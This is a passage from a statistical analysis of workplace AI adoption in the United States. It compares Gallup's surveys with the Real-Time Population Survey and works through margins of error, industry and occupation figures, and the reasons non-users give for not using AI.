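The evidence that few people were joining is weaker. Makridis found that the rate at which non-users took up AI had been fairly stable, and inferred that new adoption had “largely plateaued by mid-2025”. But a stable rate means that a similar fraction of the remaining non-users kept starting, so total use could stay flat only if nearly as many people stopped. In that case, many people would have started using AI in the fourth quarter, and it would be more interesting to ask why so many others stopped.

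Some of these moves probably reflect inconsistent answers, which make people appear to start and stop using AI more often than they do. An employee who reports using AI a few times a week in August and never in November may have changed jobs, or may have had a different idea of what counts as AI. A table of moves in both directions for the fourth quarter alone would help, but neither Gallup's quarterly releases nor Makridis's paper provides one.

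Makridis's longer-run conclusion also seems to conflict with the breadth-and-depth calculation, in which breadth accounts for about nine of the 14 points that frequent use gained between 2024 and the end of 2025. They differ mostly in whom they count as new. Makridis counts someone who first tried AI in late 2024 and became a frequent user a year later as an existing user, but that person also helped to raise total use. Many of the people who began using AI more often in 2025 had only recently started using it.

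### Why people might use AI more as they gain experience

If people need time to find uses for AI, a surge of new users should lead to a rise in frequent use some months later. Total use grew by 18 percentage points between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, so by November many fairly recent users might have been finding more to do with it.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues offer some evidence for this kind of learning in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In four rounds of their Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026, they showed each worker the ten tasks that a government database ranks as most important for their occupation. Workers chose the tasks they regularly did and then the ones for which they used generative AI.

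Among 6,565 workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users. The comparison adjusts for age, sex, occupation and the number of tasks in the job. Bick and colleagues describe the difference as 9%, which is its share of the 4.7 tasks that the average worker does with or without AI. It would be a larger share of the tasks done with AI.

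Early users may be keener on AI than late ones, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge. An enthusiast who started in 2024 might have used AI for as many tasks in the first week as now. Differences between workers matter a lot. The task alone explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the individual worker together explain 44%.

A second test is designed to avoid this problem. It compares workers in similar occupations who share a task but differ in how commonly people use AI for their other tasks. If workers whose other tasks are better suited to AI also use it more for the shared task, experience may have carried over from the rest of the job. Bick and colleagues measured suitability by how often *other* people used AI for those tasks, so that a worker's own enthusiasm would not affect the measure. They estimate that using AI for an extra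 10% of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by about 5.5 percentage points. The estimate depends on AI enthusiasts not tending to end up in jobs with more AI-friendly tasks within broad occupations. That assumption is doubtful, though less so than assuming that early and late users are equally keen.

Gallup has found a similar link between how often people use AI and how many things they use it for. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 22% of frequent users used AI for help with coding in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 8% of infrequent users. The figures were 21% and 8% for automating processes, and 21% and 9% for managing tasks, schedules or projects. Frequent users were also more likely to use AI for common purposes such as writing and general problem-solving.

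People who find AI useful have a reason to try it for other tasks, and Gallup's productivity figures fit this explanation. Of employees who used AI for one or two purposes, 45% said it had improved their productivity, compared with 66% of those who used it for three or four, 78% for five or six and 90% for seven or more. As Kemp points out, people who see more value in AI may look for more ways to use it, but some jobs also offer more opportunities than others. For example, a programmer may use AI every day from the start for coding, which a nurse may never have a reason to do.

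Kemp also writes that employees "most often begin with writing or research applications". The survey shows that these are the most common uses, but not that people start with them. To find that out, Gallup would have to ask the same employees at different times what they use AI for, or at least ask them what they tried first.

For the same reason, neither study can show that the same people began using AI more often in the fourth quarter of 2025. Bick and colleagues compare longer-standing users with newer ones across four surveys, and Kemp compares frequent users with infrequent ones half a year later. Both differences could exist even if nobody changed their habits that quarter. They are also differences in the number of tasks or purposes people use AI for, and a worker can add a second use without using AI on more days.

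Conditions at work may matter as much as experience. In organizations that make AI available, Gallup found that 88% of employees who strongly agreed that it fitted well with their systems and processes used it frequently, compared with 55% of other employees. Frequent use was also more common among employees whose managers actively supported AI use (78%, compared with 44% of others) and those whose organizations encouraged experiments (72%, compared with 44%). Employers could therefore get occasional users to use AI more often by connecting it to the software they already use. Gallup's measure of organizational adoption rose by only one point in the fourth quarter, so new rollouts probably explain little of that quarter's rise in frequent use. Employers that already had AI may have been making it easier to use, though.

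Bick and colleagues' data on time spent fit less well with the idea that users in general were doing more. Among people who used generative AI for their jobs, average weekly hours of use were flat between November 2024 and May 2026, even as the share of workers using it grew. Newcomers may have pulled the average down and hidden an increase among experienced users, but that explanation is weaker if few people were joining in late 2025, as this reading supposes. Or people may have used AI on more days but for less time each day, which would raise Gallup's figure for frequent use without raising weekly hours.

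## The case that AI use was still spreading

If adoption had levelled off, or if growth came only from existing users doing more, the number of workers using AI must have almost stopped rising in late 2025. Gallup's survey is not precise enough to establish that. The one-point rise it found is consistent with no growth, but also with growth of two points, which would be close to the usual pace. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers about generative AI, recorded its fastest growth in the quarter that Gallup found flat.

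### The margin of error for a change

*Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?* (Kemp, 2026), which reprints the January release with Gallup's table of survey methods, gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.0 percentage points for both the third and fourth quarters of 2025. That margin applies to the result of a single survey, but the dispute is about the difference between two surveys.

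The table also lists each survey's design effect, the factor by which weighting and similar features increase the variance of a result compared with a simple random sample of the same size. It was 2.46 in August and 2.26 in November, so the 23,068 people who answered in August gave Gallup about as much information as a simple random sample of 9,400, and the 22,368 who answered in November gave about as much as one of 9,900.

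For a share *p* among *n* respondents, with design effect *D*, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*D* × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, at 1.01 points for August and 0.99 for November, in line with Gallup's figures. The difference between two surveys contains the chance errors of both. If those errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(1.0² + 1.0²), or about 1.4 points.

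So the true change in total use could have been anything from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. Even if use had not changed, two surveys of this size would differ by a point or more about one time in six.

Frequent and daily use have smaller margins of error because shares far from 50% vary less from sample to sample. The last column of the table also allows for rounding, which could have added or removed up to one point.

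| Measure | Rise from Q3 to Q4 2025 | Margin for the rise | Range from sampling error | Range with rounding as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | 1 point | ±1.4 | −0.4 to 2.4 | −1.4 to 3.4 |
| Frequent use | 3 points | ±1.2 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| Daily use | 2 points | ±0.9 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.1 to 3.9 |

Frequent and daily use almost certainly rose, though daily use may have risen very little. Total use may have risen or fallen. Makridis reports a more precise figure for it, a rise of 0.8 points, which removes most of the uncertainty from rounding and implies a true change of between −0.6 and 2.2 points.

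These margins are slightly too wide because they are calculated as if Gallup had questioned entirely different people in August and November. When the same person answers both surveys, a lasting habit affects both results equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

By a rough estimate, the overlap in respondents between surveys reduces the margin for the change in total use from 1.4 to about 1.2 points. Makridis's 46,067 pairs of answers cover five intervals between surveys, so each interval has about 9,200 pairs, or around 40% of the respondents in a typical survey. The rates of movement that Makridis found imply a correlation of about 0.6 between being a user in one survey and being a user in the next. The overlap may have been larger between surveys only three months apart, but even if everybody had answered both, the margin would still be more than 0.8 points.

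### Was it a slow quarter all the same?

The same arithmetic also suggests that the fourth quarter of 2025 was unusual. Total use rose from 40% in the second quarter of 2025 to 53% in August 2026, an average of 2.6 points a quarter. The fourth quarter's rise was 1.6 points below that average, which is more than the margin of error.

If total use had grown by exactly 2.6 points every quarter, a given pair of consecutive surveys would show a rise of one point or less only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence against steady growth, because people noticed the fourth quarter for being slow. The chance that at least one of the five quarters would look that slow is about 6%, or nearer 2% after allowing for repeat respondents. Perfectly steady growth is therefore unlikely, though few people would expect it of a new technology. A true fourth-quarter rise of between half a point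 and two points would fit the data well.

Growth that quarter also varied by industry. Kemp reported that total use had risen by six points in finance and five in professional services, which is hard to reconcile with a general halt. But the industry samples are much smaller. With 1,200 respondents in an industry, for example, the margin of error for a change between two quarters would be about six points.

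Part of the apparent slowdown may come from an error in the August survey. If the August figure was too high, it overstated the third quarter's rise and understated the fourth's. For example, if the true figure was 44% rather than 45%, which is within the margin of error, total use rose by four points and then two, rather than five and then one.

Chance can't plausibly explain the whole slowdown, though. For growth to have been equal in both quarters, the true August figure would have to be 43%, about four standard errors below Gallup's result, and random sampling almost never produces an error that large. The fall in growth was four points, from five to one, which is also more than its margin of error of about 2.5 points. Rounding could have exaggerated the fall by up to two points, so the evidence for a slowdown is good but not conclusive.

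The August result might also have been unusual for reasons other than chance. Gallup's earlier surveys on the question were all in May, so nobody knows whether answers differ in the summer, when many people are on vacation and most schools are closed. The August survey also had the largest design effect of the five surveys up to the end of 2025, which suggests that its respondents needed heavier weighting to match the population. Both are reasons not to rely heavily on the August figure of 45%, though neither shows that it was too high.

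### The Real-Time Population Survey

The Real-Time Population Survey, run by economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, provides an independent measure for the same months. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) describes the survey, which has tracked the US labor market since 2020 and added questions on generative AI in 2024. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, conducts it online among adults aged 18 to 64. Many of its questions are copied word for word from the government's Current Population Survey so that the economists can check their results against official ones.

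The respondents come from a pool of about 15 million people who signed up online, so they start out less representative than Gallup's randomly recruited panel. Qualtrics compensates by inviting set proportions of people by age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. It drops anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers. Bick and colleagues say respondents receive 30% to 50% of the $5.50 each completed survey costs, or roughly $1.65 to $2.75.

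The economists then weight the answers to match the official survey. Unlike Gallup, they include occupation in the weights, so the result should not be inflated if the sample has too many office workers. But weighting can't correct for a greater interest in technology among people who take paid online surveys.

Bick and colleagues checked for this bias in 2024 by putting the same questions to a different online panel. In that panel, 27.1% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26.5% in their own survey, the Real-Time Population Survey. But both panels were online, so they could share the same bias. A survey by the Pew Research Center is a better test because it selected people by postal address and included some without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of adults under 65 told Pew that they had ever used ChatGPT. About 29% reported using it in the Real-Time Population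 Survey that August and November. The results are close, and ChatGPT's rapid spread in the months between could explain some of the difference. However, agreement in 2024 doesn't rule out that paid survey-takers adopted AI faster than other workers in 2025.

The survey defines generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then asks employed respondents, “Do you use Generative AI for your job?” The economists modelled this yes-or-no question on one that the government first asked about computers in 1984.

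Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish the results as a data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The changes in the table use the unrounded figures.

| Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | −2.3 |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | +1.7 |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | +2.3 |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | +2.3 |
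| November 2025 | 40.7% | +3.4 |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | +2.7 |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | +1.8 |

Allen, writing when the series ran only to November 2025, noted that the latest quarter had seen the strongest growth yet in use for work. That quarter's growth was still the strongest after the next two surveys. The latest published result is from May 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), an online tracker updated in November 2026, included nothing newer from this survey.

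The 2024 levels are higher than Bick and colleagues first published. They originally reported 26.5% for August and November combined, while the current series averages about 32% for the same two surveys. This revision is larger than any quarterly change in the table, so comparing an old figure with a new one would give a badly wrong growth rate.

### Testing the other survey in the same way

The Real-Time Population Survey is much smaller than Gallup's. Its four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026 included 13,920 workers, or about 3,500 each. If they were simple random samples, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points for one survey and 2.3 points for a change between two. The true rise between August and November 2025 could then have been from 1.1 to 5.7 points.

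Weighting makes the real margin of error wider. If weighting increased the variance as much as in Gallup's survey, the margin of error for a change would be about 3.5 points, and the range would barely include zero. Margins of error also have no strict meaning for a sample of volunteers, so these figures are only a guide.

The series can be noisy, so a single survey can give the wrong impression of the trend. The share of workers using generative AI fell in November 2024 but has risen in every survey since. For the same reason, the strong fourth quarter of 2025 is not evidence that adoption was speeding up. Growth averaged 2.4 points a quarter from November 2024 to May 2026, and no single quarter differed from that by more than about a point.

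The gap between the two surveys may also be chance. Total AI use rose by one point in Gallup's survey and generative AI use rose by 3.4 points in the other, a difference of 2.4 points. The margin of error for that difference is √(2.3² + 1.4²), or about 2.7 points, even before allowing for weighting in the smaller survey. So it is quite possible that both surveys sampled the same underlying growth, with Gallup's result a little below it and the other's somewhat above.

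In that case, the best estimate would be an average that counts the more precise survey more heavily. That average is an increase of about 1.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.2, or about 1.3 points if weighting affects the Real-Time Population Survey as much as it affects Gallup's. Either would be a real increase, though a slower one than usual for Gallup's series.

Data on personal use do not support the idea that the November sample inflated the figure for work by happening to include unusually keen AI users. Such people would probably have used AI more in their private lives too, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows personal use rising by only 1.1 points that quarter, from 48.6% to 49.7% of adults. The check is imperfect because that series includes people without jobs.

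### More users, with the same habits

The Real-Time Population Survey also differs from Gallup's on how often workers use AI. Workers who say they use generative AI for their jobs report how many days they used it in the previous week, and those who used it every workday count as daily users. Allen gives the shares for November 2025 and their changes over the year, which together give the 2024 figures.

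| | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| Used it at least once in the past week | 26.3% | 35.2% |
| Used it every workday in the past week | 9.1% | 12% |
| Weekly users as a share of all users | 85% | 86% |
| Daily users as a share of all users | 29% | 29% |

The number of users grew by almost a third, but the proportions who used AI weekly and daily hardly changed. Growth over the year therefore came almost entirely from more people using AI rather than from people using it more often, the reverse of what Gallup found in the fourth quarter.

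The contrast looks sharper in the fourth quarter alone. The Economist reported daily use of 12.6% for August 2025, so the November figure of 12% implies a slight fall, while daily use in Gallup's survey rose. Both of the Real-Time Population Survey's figures appear to be shares of all workers, not only of AI users. ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey* (2026), the St. Louis Fed's list of the survey's data series, labels daily use and adoption for work as percentages of employed adults.

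The 0.6-point fall is well within the margin of error, which is at least 1.5 points. But it differs from Gallup's two-point rise by 2.6 points, which is more than the margin of error for that difference, about 1.8 to 2.5 points depending on the effect of weighting. Chance alone is therefore a less convincing explanation for this gap than for the gap in adoption, although rounding in Gallup's figures could account for up to one point.

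The surveys also define daily use differently, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Gallup lets employees judge whether they use AI “daily”, while the other survey counts only people who used it every workday in the past week. Daily use also seems harder to measure consistently than overall use. When Bick and colleagues put their questions to a second panel in 2024, the share of workers using generative AI was similar in both panels, but the share using it daily was 9.0% in one and 6.6% in the other.

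The measured growth in daily use also varies with the starting month. The Economist found a half-point rise from August to August, while Allen found a rise of 2.9 points, or 32%, from November to November. Adoption was high in August 2024 and fell in the next survey, so starting from August makes later growth look weak. The Economist's evidence that daily use had stalled therefore depends heavily on the August 2024 survey.

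### Hours of work

The economists also use the survey to estimate the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. Respondents say how long they used it on the days when they did, and the economists combine this with respondents' days and hours of work. The answers are in broad time brackets, so the estimates are rough. At first, Bick and colleagues could only estimate that workers used generative AI for between 1% and 5% of all work hours in 2024.

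*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of workers who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The post concludes that more workers were trying generative AI and that existing users were “leaning on it more heavily”.

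The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful. Between November 2024 and May 2026, the share of workers using generative AI grew by 46%. If the average user had kept spending the same proportion of work time on it, that growth would have raised the share of work hours from 4.1% to 6.0%. Heavier use by the average user could explain only the remaining 0.3 points, which could easily be due to rounding and sampling error.

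Time savings follow the same pattern. The survey asks people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the average saving across all workers, counting non-users as saving nothing, at 1.4% of work hours in November 2024 and 2.2% in May 2026. Growth in the number of users alone would have raised it to about 2.1%.

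In the disputed quarter, the estimated time saved with AI rose from 1.75% to 2.00% of all work hours. Growth in the number of users alone would have raised it to about 1.9%. The rest could come from slightly larger savings per user, but again the difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

These measures may miss some growth among the heaviest users, because the top bracket for time saved is “more than 4” hours a week. A programmer whose time saved rose from five hours to fifteen would give the same answer both times. The measures also rely on people's own guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Even so, they show little sign that deeper use was the main source of growth in late 2025.

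### Do the two surveys count the same people?

If the gap between the surveys is not chance, it may come from differences in what they ask and whom they ask.

| | Gallup | Real-Time Population Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | any AI that does or enhances a task people normally perform | generative AI only |
| Question | how often, with seven answers | whether the worker uses it, yes or no |
| Who counts as a user | those who use it at least a few times a year | everyone who says yes |
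| Workers covered | aged 18 or over, working for an organization | employed adults aged 18 to 64 |
| Respondents | panel recruited at random | commercial panel that people join online |
| Workers per survey in late 2025 | 22,000 to 23,000 | about 3,500 |
| Occupation used in weighting | no | yes |

Age is an unlikely explanation. Makridis's sample from Gallup's survey leaves out nearly everyone over 65, and total use still rose by only 0.8 points.

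The difference in which technologies the surveys cover could matter more. For example, an employee who already used AI translation software and first tried ChatGPT in October would be a new user in the Real-Time Population Survey but not in Gallup's. Generative AI use can therefore grow faster than total AI use as workers add it to older AI tools or replace those tools with it.

The form of the question could have a similar effect, which would weaken the case that AI was reaching new people. Someone who uses a chatbot three times a year counts toward Gallup's total use but might well answer no to “Do you use Generative AI for your job?” because it sounds like a question about a habit. If that person starts using a chatbot every week, Gallup records more frequent use but no change in total use, while the other survey records a new user.

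There is some evidence that the Real-Time Population Survey includes fewer such occasional users. In November 2025, 86% of its users had used generative AI in the past week, whereas about 57% of Gallup's users used AI at least a few times a week. The first threshold is lower, since a single use in the week meets it, but the gap is wide. The 3.4-point rise in generative AI use is also closer to Gallup's three-point rise in frequent use than to its one-point rise in total use. Some of the apparent newcomers may therefore have been occasional users, by Gallup's measure, who became regular ones.

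That explanation cannot account for the fall in daily use, but it could still be right if most of these people moved from rare to weekly use. Asking the same workers both questions would easily test it. Without that test, a rise in the Real-Time Population Survey shows that generative AI was becoming a normal part of more people's jobs, but not that all of those people were new to it.

The surveys agree much better over a longer period. From May to November 2025, total use in Gallup's survey rose by six points, from 40% to 46%, and generative AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey rose by 5.7 points, from 35.1% to 40.7%. They differ mainly on how much of that growth came before August. Gallup's figure was higher by 4.9 points in May, 7.6 in August and 5.3 in November. An unusually high August result from Gallup could explain the wider gap that month, but so could an unusually low one from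 the Real-Time Population Survey.

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, the survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a recent decline in AI use at work, while the Real-Time Population Survey and Gallup's survey show continued increases toward 50%. Wording can't explain why the Hartley survey differs from the Real-Time Population Survey, since both use the same question. The increase in Gallup's much larger survey is a further reason to doubt the decline.

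## Which workers were not yet using AI, and why

AI use at work would level off if almost everyone who could use it already did. In late 2025, 54% of employees still did not count as AI users in Gallup's survey. About three-quarters of them had jobs that tied them to a workplace. AI use in such jobs was low but had doubled since 2023. Roughly the other quarter of these employees had the kind of desk job that most AI users had.

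### Job type and rank

Gallup calls a job remote-capable if the employee says it could reasonably be done remotely, regardless of where they actually work. Kemp reported that in the fourth quarter of 2025, two-thirds of employees in such jobs used AI, compared with a third of employees in other jobs. Use also rose with rank, and was lowest among individual contributors, who manage nobody.

| Group | Total use, Q4 2025 | Frequent use, Q2 2023 | Frequent use, Q4 2025 |
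|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable jobs | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| Other jobs | 32% | 8% | 17% |
| Leaders | 69% | 17% | 44% |
| Managers | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Individual contributors | 40% | 9% | 23% |

Kemp notes that leaders more often have office-based, remote-capable jobs, so part of the gap in AI use between ranks is due to differences in the type of work.

The share of employees with remote-capable jobs can also be calculated from these figures. If that share is *r*, then 66*r* + 32(1 − *r*) = 46, so *r* is 14 ÷ 34, or about 41%. The same calculation gives 39% from frequent use and 42% from daily use, which was 19% in remote-capable jobs and 7% in others. Of every 100 employees, then, about 41 had remote-capable jobs, and 14 of them were not counted as AI users. Of the 59 in other jobs, about 40 were not.

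Total AI use had also risen in jobs that people cannot do remotely, from 15% in 2023 to 32%, while in remote-capable jobs it had risen from 28% to 66%. If the mix of jobs stayed about the same, non-remote jobs accounted for about ten of the 25 percentage points that national use gained over that period.

The pattern is similar for income. Makridis found that by early 2026, nearly 46% of employees with household incomes of $180,000 or more used AI frequently, compared with about 19% of those below $48,000. In 2023, the share was between 8% and 11% in most income groups. Occasional use differed much less by income, so the gap opened mainly because higher-income employees were more likely to become frequent users.

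### Industries in the fourth quarter

The national total rose by one point in the fourth quarter, but few industries changed by a similar amount. In the table, the third-quarter figures come from Kemp for total use and Axios for frequent use. The fourth-quarter figures come from Kemp, except those for frequent use in finance (Makridis) and healthcare (Becker's Hospital Review).

| Industry | Total use, Q3 | Total use, Q4 | Change in points | Frequent use, Q3 | Frequent use, Q4 | Change in points |
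|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 76% | 77% | +1 | 50% | 57% | +7 |
| Finance | 58% | 64% | +6 | 33% | 40% | +7 |
| Professional services | 57% | 62% | +5 | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| Healthcare | 37% | 41% | +4 | 21% | 25% | +4 |
| Retail | 33% | 33% | 0 | 18% | 19% | +1 |

Only technology clearly fits the pattern of existing users using AI more while few people start using it. Kemp saw "signs of leveling" in the number of users there. In finance and professional services, total use rose almost as fast as frequent use, so most of the growth could have come from new users. Retail had the lowest total use of any industry Kemp described, yet its total use did not grow. If adoption stops only when an industry runs out of suitable workers, it should have stopped last in retail.

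Manufacturing gained three points, to 41%. The average gain across these six industries was about three points, three times the national gain. If these industries employ about half of all workers, total use must have fallen by about a point in the rest of the economy, which includes schools, government, hotels and construction. Use there may really have fallen, but chance is a more likely explanation because the industry samples are so small.

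### A ceiling that did not hold

A simple model shows how adoption might have run out of room. Suppose that AI use in all remote-capable jobs could rise to 77%, the level in technology, and that use in other jobs stayed at 32%. Total use would then stop at:

0.41 × 77% + 0.59 × 32% ≈ 50.5%

Total use reached 53% in August 2026, according to Gallup, which is above that limit. Rounding in the published figures could raise the limit to 51.8% at most, so at least one of the two assumptions was probably wrong. If the limit had held, the workforce would already have been within five points of it at 46%, and a slow quarter would have been expected.

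If use in other jobs had really stayed at 32%, use in remote-capable jobs would have had to reach 83%. If use in remote-capable jobs had stopped at 77%, use in other jobs would have had to rise to about 36%. If use had kept growing in both groups in the same proportions as between 2023 and 2025, when it rose a little more than twice as many points in remote-capable jobs as in others, it would have reached about 76% in remote-capable jobs and 37% in others.

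The third possibility is the most natural guess, and it gives less reason to expect growth to continue at the same pace. If it is right, use in remote-capable jobs would now be about as high as use in technology was when Kemp saw signs of leveling. Further growth would depend more on nurses, shop assistants and factory workers, among whom AI has spread more slowly.

However, 77% may not be a limit even in technology. In early 2026, Makridis found that about 82% of workers in technology and mathematics used AI, roughly 60% frequently and another 22% occasionally. Makridis groups industries differently from Gallup's quarterly releases, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

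### Which groups supplied the growth

Gallup's industry figures for August 2026 show that daily AI use grew most where it was already common. From the fourth quarter of 2025 to August, it rose from 31% to 44% in technology and from 16% to 24% in professional services, while the national figure rose by four percentage points. Daily use in August was 29% in finance and ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries Gallup lists.

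Daily use shows where people rely on AI most, but not where new users came from. Makridis's comparison of mid-2025 with the two quarters that followed is more helpful on that point, because it also covers industries:

- **Technology and mathematics:** frequent use rose by nine or ten points and occasional use fell by about five, so total use grew by four or five points.
- **Healthcare:** frequent use rose by seven or eight points.
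- **Retail and sales:** both frequent and occasional use rose.
- **Hospitality, travel and food:** neither changed much.

The growth in retail and sales does not necessarily contradict Gallup's flat fourth quarter for retail, because Makridis's category also includes other sales work and the comparison covers growth just before and just after that quarter. Whatever the exact timing, AI was gaining users in at least one large industry with few desk jobs.

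The pattern is similar by rank. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, up seven, six and three points in half a year. Leaders gained the most, but individual contributors greatly outnumber the other two groups. The fourth-quarter totals imply that individual contributors make up roughly 60% to 80% of employees, so their three-point gain accounts for about half of the four-point national rise.

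### Occupations and tasks

Gallup's groups are broad. Healthcare, for example, includes surgeons, billing clerks and cleaners, who have little in common when it comes to AI. Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers only generative AI, can be divided into narrower groups. Bick and colleagues used its four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 to calculate the share of workers in an occupation who use AI for their job, and the share of workers performing a given task who use AI for that task.

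| | Share who use AI |
|---|---|
| **Occupations** | |
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
| Information security analysts | 85.4% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% |
| **Tasks** | |
| Reading documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
| Preparing research reports | 60.7% |
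| Analyzing data to identify trends | 57.5% |
| Driving trucks | none reported |
| Collecting biological specimens from patients | none reported |

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as “widespread but shallow”. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but at least half did so in only 40% of occupations. More than 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% had rates above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone used AI, workers used it for different parts of the job.

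This makes it unlikely that suitable workers had run out. Even for the task where AI use was most common, nearly four in ten of the people who did it were not using AI for it. Many non-users therefore work alongside people who do the same job with AI. AI use could grow even if the technology doesn't improve, although some of those non-users may have tried AI and decided against it.

Economists often estimate how far AI could spread using exposure scores, which predict the occupations and tasks AI is most likely to affect. Bick and colleagues compared several such scores with actual use. Individual scores explained 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks.

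The largest prediction errors included both overestimates and underestimates of AI use. A common score implied that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% did. Clerical workers in general used AI less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules limit these workers' use of AI, and that some of them may have modest technology skills. AI use was also lower than predicted for tasks in which errors have serious consequences, such as prescribing treatment.

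AI use was about twice as high as predicted in other occupations, including computer and office machine repairers (75.7%), special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%). Their work is manual or face to face, but it also involves planning, looking things up and writing to people. Bick and colleagues found that occupations like these tend to give workers a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs. Workers with that freedom can try a chatbot without asking anyone.

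These figures for individual occupations are less certain, because a survey of 14,000 people includes few workers from each one. If 50 laundry workers answered, the margin of error would be about 14 points. The broader pattern among clerical workers is more reliable because it draws on many occupations.

Dividing jobs into remote-capable and other jobs is a crude exposure score, and it fails in similar ways. Much clerical work is done at a desk, yet few receptionists use AI. Most special education teachers use it, even though they work mostly in person. A ceiling on AI use based on job type will therefore be too high for some workers and too low for others.

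### The reasons non-users give

When Gallup asked employees who did not use AI for their single main reason, the most common answer, given by 44%, was that they did not believe it could help with their work (Kemp, *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*, 2025). Only 16% said they lacked access to AI tools at their organization. Another 11% did not want to change how they worked, 10% did not know how to use the tools, and 8% felt unsafe using them.

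Taken at face value, these answers imply a much higher ceiling than the one based on job type. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 49% of employees never used AI. If 44% of that group never start because AI could not help them, about 22% of the workforce is ruled out and total use could still reach 78%. This estimate is generous in assuming that everyone else could eventually start, but too strict in assuming that nobody in the 44% would change their mind.

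Gallup asked a different question in February 2026, and the order of the answers changed. The question covered only organizations that make AI available, and respondents could give several reasons. The table shows the results, as reported in Kemp's 2026 article on adopters and holdouts.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 |
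| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 |

Kemp concludes that usefulness and ethics are the most significant barriers to starting, because doubts about them separate non-users from infrequent users more clearly than privacy or habit does (last column). Infrequent users share most of the non-users' worries about privacy and much of their attachment to existing habits, yet they use AI. The percentages alone do not support Kemp's ranking, since habit was the most common of these reasons and usefulness the least common.

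That is a sensible way to look for what matters, but it cannot show whether people's views of AI came before their use of it. Someone who tries AI and finds a use for it will stop saying that it cannot help, so using AI may have caused some of the 17-point gap. People may also avoid AI out of habit and give a more principled reason when asked.

The two surveys also describe different people. In organizations that have adopted AI, most employees already use it, so the remaining non-users are few and probably unusually determined not to. Ethical objections may be much less common among non-users elsewhere, many of whom have had little reason to think about the issue. The 2025 survey is therefore the better guide to the typical non-user in late 2025.

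Many non-users are probably right, at least for now, that AI cannot help them. Bick and colleagues found no reported AI use for driving trucks or preparing treatment areas. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), Kemp reported that even among employees who use AI, those in service and office support jobs were more likely than others to say that it had little effect on their productivity or a negative one.

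Healthcare workers who used AI stood out in the same survey for reporting large gains, although most people in their industry had not been using it a few months earlier. Either AI suits only some healthcare jobs, or many workers had not yet seen what it could do in theirs. If the second explanation is even partly right, some non-users will change their minds once a colleague shows them a use that works.

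### What employers provide

Few non-users gave lack of access as their reason, but employers might still affect use by choosing tools that suit the work and telling people they may use them. The share of employees who said their organization had adopted AI rose from 37% in August 2025 and 38% in November to 41% in February 2026, 47% in May and 49% in August. Large employers count for more in the August figure because it is a share of employees, although Gallup's running page at one point describes it as a share of organizations.

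Kemp explains that unsure respondents had to guess until Gallup added "don't know" as an answer in August 2025. The share saying yes had risen from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025, but joining the results from before and after the change produces a seven-point fall that probably never happened. Among employees who gave a definite answer in August 2025, 48% said yes, which suggests that adoption was still rising slowly. That comparison assumes that unsure employees would have guessed in the same proportions as everyone else answered.

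In August 2025, 26% of individual contributors did not know whether their organization had adopted AI, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Part-time and on-site employees were also less likely to know. An employer may have bought AI tools that many of its front-line staff have never heard of, in which case the purchase will have done little to increase AI use among them.

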